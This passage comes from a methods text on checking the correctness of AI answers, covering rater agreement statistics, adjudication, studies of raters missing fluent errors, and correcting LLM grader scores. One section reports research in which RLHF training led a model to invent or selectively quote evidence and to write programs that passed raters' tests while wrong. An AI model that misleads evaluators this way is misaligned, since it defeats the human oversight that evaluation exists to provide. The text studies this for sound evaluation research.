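The evaluators gave the same label to 6 + 32 + 0 + 3 = 41 pairs, so raw agreement is 51%. One evaluator chose "both good" for 55% of pairs and the other for 70%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.55 × 0.70, or 38.5%, of pairs. The same calculation gives 4.7% for "program better", 1.8% for "expert better" and 0% for "both bad", which one evaluator never used. These add up to a chance agreement of 45%, so kappa is (0.5125 − 0.4502) / (1 − 0.4502), or 0.11.

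That agreement is barely better than chance, but the evaluators chose opposite winners on only two pairs. In 34 of their 39 disagreements, one evaluator called both versions good and the other picked a winner. This form of kappa counts these disagreements as heavily as opposite choices. The evaluators also had no instructions on whether to accept changes that left an answer's main point intact.

Kappa is also imprecise because it was estimated from only 80 pairs. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.31, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the pairs came from 20 questions.

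In a correctness check, it helps to calculate agreement on each answer as well as on the four-way label. If we read "program better" as accepting the program's version and rejecting the expert's, these evaluators agreed on 79% of the program's versions and 68% of the expert's. This conversion is exact for four-way correctness labels but only approximate here, because an evaluator can prefer one version and still find the other acceptable.

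### Why kappa falls when most answers are right

Suppose that two raters each judge 95% of answers correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 90.5% of answers whatever the test, but kappa depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct:

| Share of answers that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa | Bennett's S | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
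| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 50% to 89%, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of 0.067. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of court decisions, a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was −0.11, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

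The other two coefficients in the table differ from kappa only in how they estimate chance agreement. Bennett's S assumes that someone labelling at random would use every label equally often, so with k labels chance agreement is 1/k. Other studies call S "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa" or "Randolph's kappa". Gwet's AC1 uses a chance estimate that shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. For two labels it is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters marked correct. On the EURECOM table, S is 0.35 and AC1 is 0.40.

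A low kappa can signal a real problem that is missed if only the highest coefficient is reported. When one rater rejects an answer, the other also rejects it about 90% of the time in the first row of the table, but only 19% of the time in the last row, where so few answers are wrong that most rejections are mistakes. The last row should worry anyone who wants to know whether these raters can identify wrong answers, but S and AC1 do not reveal the problem.

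*RupeeBias* (2026) reports the prevalence-adjusted coefficient and omits kappa as uninformative. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which is better practice. Its kappa was exactly zero for some tasks because one rater gave every item the same label, which always makes chance agreement equal observed agreement.

Organisers should publish the full table of paired labels so that readers can calculate any agreement coefficient. They should also report raw agreement, kappa with a margin of error, one coefficient that is less sensitive to imbalanced labels, and how often the raters agreed on rejections. Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" add little, and James notes that their thresholds are not universally accepted.

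### The TREC-8 study

In a study published in 2000, Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice of NIST used the TREC-8 competition to test whether disagreement changes the result of an evaluation, which none of these coefficients measures. Three assessors independently judged the responses to each of the 198 scored questions. They disagreed on only 6% of the answer strings, but most strings were plainly wrong and so easy to agree on. Voorhees and Tice also measured overlap, the number of strings that all three assessors accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. The mean overlap was 0.64, so on average the assessors disagreed about more than a third of the strings that at least one of them accepted.

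Many disputes were about how much detail an answer needed. For a question about when French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille, some assessors accepted "July 14" and some accepted "1789", while all accepted the full date. Other disputes were about what the question meant, such as whether "the Taj Mahal" could refer to the casino in Atlantic City.

Systems in TREC-8 could return up to five ranked answers to each question. A system earned 1 point if its first answer was correct, half a point if the first correct answer came second, a third if it came third, and so on. Its score was the average over all questions. One system's score for the same set of answers varied widely, from 0.564 to 0.676, depending on whose judgements counted.

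However, the ranking of the 41 runs (a run is one set of answers that a team submits) hardly changed. Rankings based on a single assessor's judgements had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.96 with the ranking based on the combined judgements. The 41 runs form 820 pairs, so fewer than 20 pairs switched order on average.

### Why rankings survive disagreement, and when they don't

Rankings are more stable than scores because a change of assessor usually moves every system's score in the same direction. Suppose that 68% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's are clearly correct, and that another 8% of each system's answers give just the year, which only a lenient assessor would accept. A strict assessor gives the systems 68% and 60%, and a lenient one gives them 76% and 68%, so A leads by 8 points with either assessor.

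Disagreement between raters can change how two systems compare if the disputed answers come mainly from one of them. Suppose 68% of A's answers are clearly correct and 6% are disputed, while B has 55% and 18%. A leads by 13 points with a strict assessor, who rejects the disputed answers, and by one point with a lenient assessor, who accepts them. A slightly larger imbalance in disputed answers would put B ahead with the lenient assessor. The choice of assessor is therefore more likely to affect a comparison between systems with different answer styles, such as one that gives full dates and one that gives only years, than a comparison between two versions of the same system.

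Voorhees repeated the test on the 2002 competition, in which systems had to return a single exact answer to each of 500 questions. Three assessors graded 15,948 responses as correct, inexact, unsupported or wrong. They disagreed on 12% of all responses, and on half of the 3,725 that at least one assessor graded as something other than wrong. One assessor graded the response as correct and another as wrong in only a quarter of the disagreements. Another 28% of the disagreements could not affect the scores, because none of the three assessors had graded the response as correct.

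When systems gave only one answer per question, each disputed judgement had more effect on their scores, and the correlation between rankings fell slightly, to 0.945 for the number of correct answers. It was 0.930 for the official score, which also rewarded systems for putting their highest-confidence answers first. Using the official score, Voorhees compared each single-assessor ranking with the ranking from the adjudicated judgements and found 177 cases in which two runs had swapped places. The two runs' scores differed by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only four of these cases, and by 0.07 or more in none.

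Voorhees also estimated how often a new set of 500 questions would reverse the order of two runs. Runs whose scores differed by 0.05 would swap places about 8% of the time, and the rate fell below 5% only when the gap reached 0.07. So different questions could also overturn most of the leads that a different assessor could.

A larger test of 5,000 questions would reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions to about a third of its size, but raters' disagreement over answers that give only a year would affect the same share of the test as before. A 2-point lead could then be statistically significant and still depend on which rater marked the answers. Organisers can check this by calculating the lead separately from each rater's labels.

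In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers rejudge which passages were relevant to the queries in a widely used 2019 test of search engines. When relevance was reduced to yes or no, the new judgements had a kappa of only about 0.3 with the originals. The system rankings from the two sets of judgements still correlated at about 0.90, but some of the strongest systems, particularly those based on large language models, moved up or down considerably.

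The leading systems also scored between 0.78 and 0.80 against the original judgements, while the researchers' own combined judgements, used as a ranking, scored 0.81. Scores above 0.81 may only mean that a system has learned the original assessors' opinions. Judging relevance depends more on opinion than checking a date does, so factual tests should reach this limit later, but they can still reach it on questions with disputed answers.

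### Six physicians and 300 medical answers

Experts disagree too, and how much depends partly on what the organisers ask them to rate. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated whether the answers were correct, were relevant and communicated risks. Each answer went to three of them, who rated it as a whole and, on a separate occasion, sentence by sentence, using up to six randomly chosen sentences.

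The table shows agreement as Randolph's kappa. The sentence ratings have two figures because Bologna and colleagues scored them sentence by sentence on a three-point scale and also as a combined yes-or-no verdict on the passage.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

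Bologna and colleagues' explanation is that a rater can check a factual claim from one sentence, but has to see the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. Risks are hardest to judge because the rater has to notice what an answer leaves out.

The high agreement on correctness needs some caution, because there were few errors to find. Sentences from the three sources had average correctness ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Two raters who accepted 97% of sentences without reading them would agree on 94%, and on a three-point scale their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.91. The physicians' kappa of 0.90 is therefore little evidence that they could recognise a wrong sentence.

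The choice of method also changed which source looked best. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook brevity for inaccuracy. That seems likely, but raters who judge one sentence at a time can miss a contradiction between sentences or an omission that makes the whole answer misleading.

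Raters took 460 seconds per answer when they rated it sentence by sentence and 239 when they rated it as a whole. Rating three sentences gave much the same results as rating six and took about as long as rating the whole answer, so sampling sentences is a reasonable compromise when answers are long. For a one-line answer, the two methods are the same.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because of carelessness, an unclear rule or a real difference of opinion, and the label alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to ask raters to explain the disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers classify short texts and say why others might disagree with them. The workers could choose from six reasons, including a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence and details that are easy to miss. A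 similar list would work for factual answers, together with a link to the source each rater relied on.

Patterns in the labels also help distinguish careless mistakes from disputes over a rule. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered across all kinds of questions or concentrated in one rater's work. Disputes over a rule cluster on one type of answer, such as bare years or surnames, and each rater judges that type consistently. Showing raters some items a second time separates the two, because a rater who reverses their own verdict probably wasn't disputing a rule.

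Even experts often reverse their own judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline category, and repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in their overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest and most lenient raters would have done little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers cut the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

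What the question left out had a clearer effect:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No notable uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The middle row is surprising because real medical uncertainty seems likely to make physicians disagree. They may still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. It helps to fix vague questions before marking starts, but this will not remove most disagreement, because the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation came from inconsistency within individual physicians.

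### What adjudication should do

The simplest form of adjudication is a third vote. It is quick and works well for careless mistakes, such as misreading a date, because a third person is unlikely to make the same one. The adjudicator should look at the evidence, correct the label and note who made the mistake. If one rater made many of these mistakes, the organisers need to check the rest of that person's work, including labels the other raters agreed with.

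A third vote is a poor way to settle a disagreement caused by an unclear rule, because it only shows which reading the third person prefers. If one adjudicator accepts "1789" as the date of the storming of the Bastille and another rejects a bare year on the next question, answers in the same test are judged by different standards. The adjudicator should instead write the missing rule, without knowing which system it favours, and apply it to every answer it covers. Answers the raters agreed on need rechecking too, since both raters may have accepted a bare year that the new rule forbids.

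Some disagreements remain even after raters have seen the same evidence and understood the same rule. Two reputable sources may give different figures, or engineers may use different standards, as with the metal-fatigue question in Humanity's Last Exam. Forcing raters to agree on a verdict would hide the dispute. As with ambiguous questions, the organisers can accept either answer or drop the question, but they can also keep it and report the score under each view. If six of the 144 answers that system A got right in the 200-question example depended on such disputes, its accuracy would be between 69% and 72%.

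Discussion can help to establish what kind of disagreement raters have, but it can also let confident raters overrule careful ones. For *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first watched three sleep technologists settle disputed recordings in person. The panel sometimes leaned towards its most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert, and jokes about each other's grading distracted them. The team therefore hid the experts' identities and backgrounds in the online version, which 36 experts used. The team also noticed that some disputes ended without argument once the technologists adjusted the display, so evaluators should check that raters have looked at the same evidence before they debate it.

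As further safeguards, the 2018 study of crowd workers had them label every text alone, then discuss disputed ones in writing under pseudonyms, in groups of three with one dissenter. Each worker gave a final verdict without seeing the others' and could choose "irresolvable", which reduced the pressure to agree. Workers with few disputes received extra texts to label, so nobody could save effort by guessing what the others would say. This precaution matters in any study where disagreement creates more work for raters.

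After adjudication, the agreed labels give the main result, but organisers should keep the original labels too. They have to calculate agreement from the original labels, because raters who have just settled their differences will agree almost perfectly. Organisers should also report how many items went to adjudication, how many of those items came from each cause of disagreement, and how many stayed unresolved.

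## Can raters tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one?

Adjudicators review only the answers that raters disagree about, so they never see a wrong answer that all the raters accept. Suppose three raters read a paragraph that sounds well informed but wrongly says Venus takes 243 Earth days to orbit the sun, and all three accept it without looking up the figure. Because they agree, the error stays in the results. Blinding and random order don't help, because they remove the influence of a system's name and position but leave the persuasive wording in the answer.

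### Two acceptance rates

The damage depends on two rates: the share of correct answers that raters accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Perfect raters would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 65%, and A's mistakes sound more plausible than B's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 65% |
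| Correct answers that raters accept | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 30% | 10% |
| Accepted and correct, as a share of all answers | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Accepted but wrong, as a share of all answers | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 69.0% | 65.3% |

A scores almost 4 points higher than B, although B is right more often. A moves ahead once raters accept more than about 21% of its wrong answers.

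If raters accept a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for both systems, the measured lead is (t − f) times the true lead. The lead shrinks, but the better system stays ahead as long as raters accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The ranking can be wrong when one system's mistakes are more convincing than the other's.

Adding questions wouldn't help, and adding raters helps less than one might expect. If three raters make mistakes independently, a majority accepts about 22% of A's wrong answers and 3% of B's, and A still leads by 68.2% to 65.5%. This estimate is optimistic because an error that convinces one rater will often convince the others.

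Correcting the scores with raters' error rates on check questions doesn't solve this, because those questions give the same rates for both systems. If the correction assumes that raters accept 20% of wrong answers, the average rate, the corrected accuracies are 65% for A and 60% for B, which still wrongly ranks A above B. A better method is to have someone thoroughly research a random sample of each system's accepted answers. Here, 17% of A's accepted answers and 5% of B's are wrong, so a sample of 100 from each would usually reveal the problem.

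### Confident wording and fluent errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers marked 300 texts themselves for comparison. The workers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones.

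The cautious texts also produced a reversal like the one in the table. The workers marked more factual errors in them than in texts written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers marked fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but the result suggests that raters can penalise a system for sounding unsure even when it makes fewer mistakes.

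To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. Workers rated these lower than the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the results above well. But the workers also reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have led them to report more errors, and a good one could lead them to report fewer.

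In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) wrote a true and a false answer to each of ten questions, and prepared each answer with and without a link to a source. The links in the false versions were broken or led to pages that did not support the answer. One false answer recommended the Penedès region of Catalonia for its Malbec, a wine the region does not produce. Ninety-six MTurk workers each rated ten answers on a four-point scale.

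Łajewska and colleagues made the errors easy to detect, but most ratings were still 3 or 4. Neither false content nor a missing or invalid source significantly lowered the workers' confidence in an answer. Their direct ratings of factual correctness are harder to interpret, because the team reports no significant effect in the text but lists a p-value of 0.014 for false content in the results, below their threshold of 0.05. Even so, the effect was too small to register on the team's scale of effect sizes. Workers may have noticed a few of the errors, since the effect of false content varied from question to question.

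In the second part of the same experiment, workers did notice when an answer covered only one side of a topic. A reader can often see that from the text alone, whereas noticing a false fact takes outside knowledge or a search.

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) collected thousands of judgements from non-expert crowd workers on whether statements were true, and found that they often matched those of professional fact-checkers. The quality of the judgements varied with the workers' experience and improved over time in longer studies. Many of the statements came from politicians, whom people may already distrust, so the results may not apply to calm, fluent answers from a language model.

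### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how often raters accept wrong answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model by rewarding it for answers people are likely to approve of. The team used it to train a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five raters then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could read the story, earned twice as much for a correct verdict, and didn't know whether the argument came from the model before or after training.

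The training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the model's mistakes more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. With the first reward, 58.5% of the raters' verdicts on the trained model were wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to invent or selectively quote evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

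Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The program that rewarded the model was not given the stories either, so training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When they repeated one of the experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

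This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for what the experiment shows about raters, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had the story in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers after the training and more than 40% even before it.

All three experiments with model-written or planted errors used models from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

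### Specialists in their own field

More recently, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested people who should be better at this. In *DeepFact* (2026), they recruited PhD students to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems, including OpenAI's and Google's research tools from 2025. Each student had published in the field, wrote the questions the reports answered, and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

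The hidden tests were 143 claims with known verdicts. In 120 of them, the team had inserted the kind of error that models make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that their sources supported. The specialists had reported high confidence, but they judged 60.8% of the claims correctly, less than the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every claim.

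The specialists accepted between 28% and 47% of the 120 false claims. Their score of 60.8% means they gave 56 wrong verdicts. At most 23 of those can be rejections of supported claims, so at least 33, and possibly all 56, were acceptances of false claims.

After the marking, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists how they had made each claim. The specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the hidden verdicts, which suggests that the verdicts were right. They could recognise the errors once someone pointed them out, but had often failed to find them on their own. With evidence gathered by AI agents, the specialists eventually reached 90.9% accuracy.

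Asking a second specialist did not reliably solve the problem. In a pilot study, second raters whose field differed even slightly often deferred to the first rater or made the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

### What helps raters find errors

None of these experiments varied only the raters' time, but the time limits were clearly tight. The stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words. Reading one takes around 15 minutes, and the raters had about three. The reference verdicts came from people with no time limit. Łajewska and colleagues paid $3 for ten answers, which at the US minimum wage covers about two and a half minutes per answer, including several questions and a written comment. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours to check, and that raters'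 attention faded over a long report. Organisers should time a few thorough checks before they set the pay and the number of answers per session.

A link to a source is little use if raters don't open it, which is another reason to ask them for the sentence they based each verdict on. But a source can be outdated, disputed or selectively quoted, so raters who are checking whether an answer is true have to look beyond that source.

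How much a rater needs to read depends on the claim. One reliable page can settle how long Venus takes to orbit the sun, but a claim about what a body of research has found may depend on details in several papers. Huang and colleagues tested programs that all used the same language model on this second kind of claim. Those that judged mainly from short search extracts were right 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 83% for one that also looked up details in the full documents. The comparison somewhat favors the better program, because the team built it and had used it to help make the test. Still, a rater who reads only the extracts on a search results page will miss the same details.

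Subject knowledge helps only if it is specific and current. In the pilot, people who worked on one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report about another branch. Professors often paid less attention to fine details than PhD students. Feeling familiar with a topic may not help. In Łajewska and colleagues' experiment, familiarity affected how accurate people thought the answers were, but people who said they knew the topic were not significantly better at telling true answers from false ones. So it makes sense to choose raters by testing them on similar claims rather than by asking what they know.

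Splitting an answer into claims makes raters check each fact instead of relying on a good overall impression. For *ASQA*, whose questions have several possible readings, raters took one reading at a time and checked whether the long answer contained the right information for it. For example, "Who won the cup?" might become one question about the men's competition and another about the women's. As with the medical answers, someone should also read the whole text to catch contradictions and omissions.

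### Why one verdict doesn't fit a long answer

A short answer can be simply right or wrong, but a long one can make dozens of claims, some true and some false. Consider two invented answers to the same question, for which a complete reply needs five key points:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 30 |
| False claims | 1 | 2 |
| Share of claims that are true | 90% | 93% |
| Key points covered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

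The four-way label is "neither correct" if "correct" means free of errors, but only B is correct if it means covering the key points. A has fewer errors, though B has a lower error rate, and the table doesn't show which errors would do more harm.

Requiring every claim to be true also penalises longer answers, even when their claims are just as reliable. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 90% chance of containing no errors, while one with 50 claims has only a 36% chance.

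In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), raters compared pairs of answers using a reference answer that experts had checked. For each of 7,323 pairs, they picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the better answer or a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and two raters agreed with a kappa of about 0.65. Three other people with doctorates later matched the recorded verdicts 83% of the time on the English questions and 77% on the Chinese ones.

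This method gives raters a clear task, but like any comparison, it doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct. Raters could also dismiss information outside the central topic as superfluous, so a false claim there might not count against an answer. The test probably also understates how hard it is to judge current systems. Fan and colleagues generated the model answers with two weak models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3, because raters would have found answers from stronger models too hard to tell apart.

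A simpler approach is to ask experts which long answer they prefer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach using ScholarQA-CS2, a test built from real computer science queries. Experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. Some of the disagreement came from comparing systems of similar quality, but the experts also had different priorities. One mostly favoured relevant and complete reports, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims.

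Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful for ranking systems but not for assessing single reports or particular qualities. On the same 60 pairs, the test's automatic score for completeness agreed with experts' overall preferences 25% of the time and with their direct ratings of completeness 58% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that organisers who want to know about one quality should ask about it directly. The test had two measures of content and two of citations, and none of them covered whether the claims were true.

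Larger collections of preferences also suggest that people reward more than truth. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) analysed about 5,000 comparisons of long answers and found that coherence and completeness predicted people's choices more strongly than factuality did. The difference may partly reflect poor measurement, because the factuality scores came from VeriScore, an automatic tool that was right on only 52.5% of claims in Huang and colleagues' test. Direct human comparisons of factuality are scarcer. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) drew on 3,478 comparisons of overall quality but only 469 of factuality.

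For long answers, organisers can replace the single verdict with the share of checked claims that are true and the share of key points covered. They should report serious errors separately, since one dangerous mistake can matter more than several wrong dates. Every rater of an answer should also check the same claims. Hwang and colleagues at first let experts choose which claims to check, while the automatic grader selected its own. When both assessed the same claims, their agreement rose to 69% on whether claims had full support and 75% on whether citations were relevant.

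If checking every claim is too expensive, raters can check a random sample of claims from many answers. This gives a fair estimate of how often a system's claims are true, but it can't show that any one answer is free of errors. If five of an answer's 100 claims are false and a rater checks ten at random, the rater has only a 42% chance of finding at least one error. Huang and colleagues instead selected about 40 important or risky claims from each report. This finds more of the errors that matter, but the error rate among those claims doesn't apply to the whole report.

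### When reading is not enough

Raters can't check some answers by reading them. Language models now produce mathematical proofs so long or specialised that few people could follow every step, and a single false step can invalidate the result. Raters may be able to say whether such a proof looks plausible without being able to check it.

In mathematics, a formal proof checker can verify a proof in place of a human rater. The proof has to be written in a language such as Lean, in which every step follows fixed logical rules, and the checker rejects it if any step fails. Fluent wording doesn't affect the result. People still need to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the original question, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement doesn't answer it. This is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

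Few other subjects have anything as conclusive. Programming comes close, since raters can run the programs, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with an average of 34 in the full set. After training, the model wrote some programs that passed all the raters' tests but were wrong.

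## What changes when a model does part of the checking?

Proof checkers and tests can settle few questions, so when a program does part of a rater's work, it is usually a language model. In one arrangement, the model marks every answer and people label a sample to measure its mistakes. In another, people judge every answer after seeing the model's verdict.

### How closely automatic graders match people

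On short factual answers, automatic graders now match people closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer questions about passages of text, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers. The best of three graders had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human marks, compared with 0.22 for exact matching. That grader's correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model had written the answers. Each answer had only one human label, so the study doesn't show how well two people would agree.

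*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares a grader's verdicts with human labels. Two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.97 between one person and the grader, 0.93 between the other person and the grader, and 0.95 between the two people.

Agreement is lower on harder material. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 marking decisions, while one agreed with the automatic grader on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), automatic grading differed from a human grader on 121 of 1,000 verdicts. Some of these were borderline. Of the 45 proofs that only the automatic graders passed, 32 had human grades of 4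 or 5, which the automatic graders' scale left out.

A high agreement rate can also hide mistakes that mostly go one way. *VisualNeedle* (2026) asks questions about crowded images, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) asks legal ones. Both compare a grader's verdicts with people's:

| | *VisualNeedle* | *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 96.4% | 88.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 3.4% | 0.9% |
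| Correct answers rejected, as a share of all answers | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy according to the grader | 47.3% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy according to people | 44.1% | 72.0% |

The grader was too lenient in the image test and too strict in the legal test, where it often rejected correct answers that lacked detail. Rechecking only the rejected answers would have found nearly all the mistakes in the legal test but almost none in the image test, so the sample that humans check has to include both accepted and rejected answers.

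Reading the disputed answers can show what went wrong. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five replies that the grader accepted. In each, the system said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer.

### Correcting the grader's score

Suppose a grader passes 65% of a system's answers, and a human-labelled sample shows that it accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the system's true accuracy is a, then 0.65 = 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a), which gives

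a = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60, or 60%

The same formula corrects human raters' scores for their mistakes on check questions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Without the correction, this grader would overstate any accuracy below 80% and understate any above it.

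The way organisers choose the sample affects how they should calculate accuracy. To get enough of each kind, they may label 100 accepted answers and 100 rejected ones. About 88 of the accepted answers and nine of the rejected ones would be correct. Calculating acceptance rates directly from those 200 labels would give 91% for correct answers and 12% for incorrect ones. The "corrected" accuracy would then be 67%, which is further from the truth than the raw score of 65%. The organisers should instead weight each group by its share of the test, which gives 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 60%.

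### The uncertainty from the sample

The acceptance rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the grader marks n answers and passes a share p of them. In a separate sample, people find m₁ correct answers, of which the grader accepts a share t, and m₀ wrong ones, of which it accepts a share f. Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error of the corrected accuracy is then

√[p(1 − p)/n + a² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)

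If the grader marks 2,000 answers and people label 200, of which 120 are correct, the standard error is 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66%. The raw score of 65% would have a narrower interval, from 63% to 67%, but that interval excludes the true accuracy.

Having the grader mark more answers doesn't reduce the standard error much. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that it shrinks only the first term under the square root and leaves the uncertainty from the human sample unchanged. Even with a million answers, the standard error would be 2.9 points.

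If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample from the same test, the organisers could use the human labels alone, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the grader has added little. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a grader must be for the correction to be worthwhile. If it is equally good with correct and wrong answers, it has to judge at least 85% of each kind correctly, and more if the system's accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though one was good enough on an easier test. The Chatbot Arena votes were preference judgements, and graders usually do better on short factual answers.

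### Getting more from the same labels

An older method makes better use of the human labels. Suppose people accept 58% of a random sample of 200 answers, while the grader passes 62% of the same 200 and 65% of the whole test. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest of the test, so the estimate should be higher than 58%. How much higher depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow people's. In this example, the best estimate adds about 0.79 of the 3-point difference between the grader's two pass rates, which gives 60.4%. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the correction above.

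Statisticians call this method control variates. In 2018, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* applied it to summaries and answers to search queries, and it reduced the number of human labels needed by only 7% to 13%. This was mainly because the automatic scores correlated weakly with the human labels. The largest possible reduction is the square of that correlation, which was 0.31 for one question-answering system, so the reduction there could not exceed about 10%. The human labels were also noisy, so even a perfect automatic score would only have halved the number needed to measure correctness.

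Better graders have made the method much more useful. With the correlation of 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found, it could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 72%, as long as the grader marks far more answers than people do.

The drawback is that people have to label a sample of every system's answers. In principle, they could instead measure the grader's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers once and reuse them for each new system, even one that is much more or less accurate. This works only if both rates are the same for every system.

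### When the grader's mistakes differ between systems

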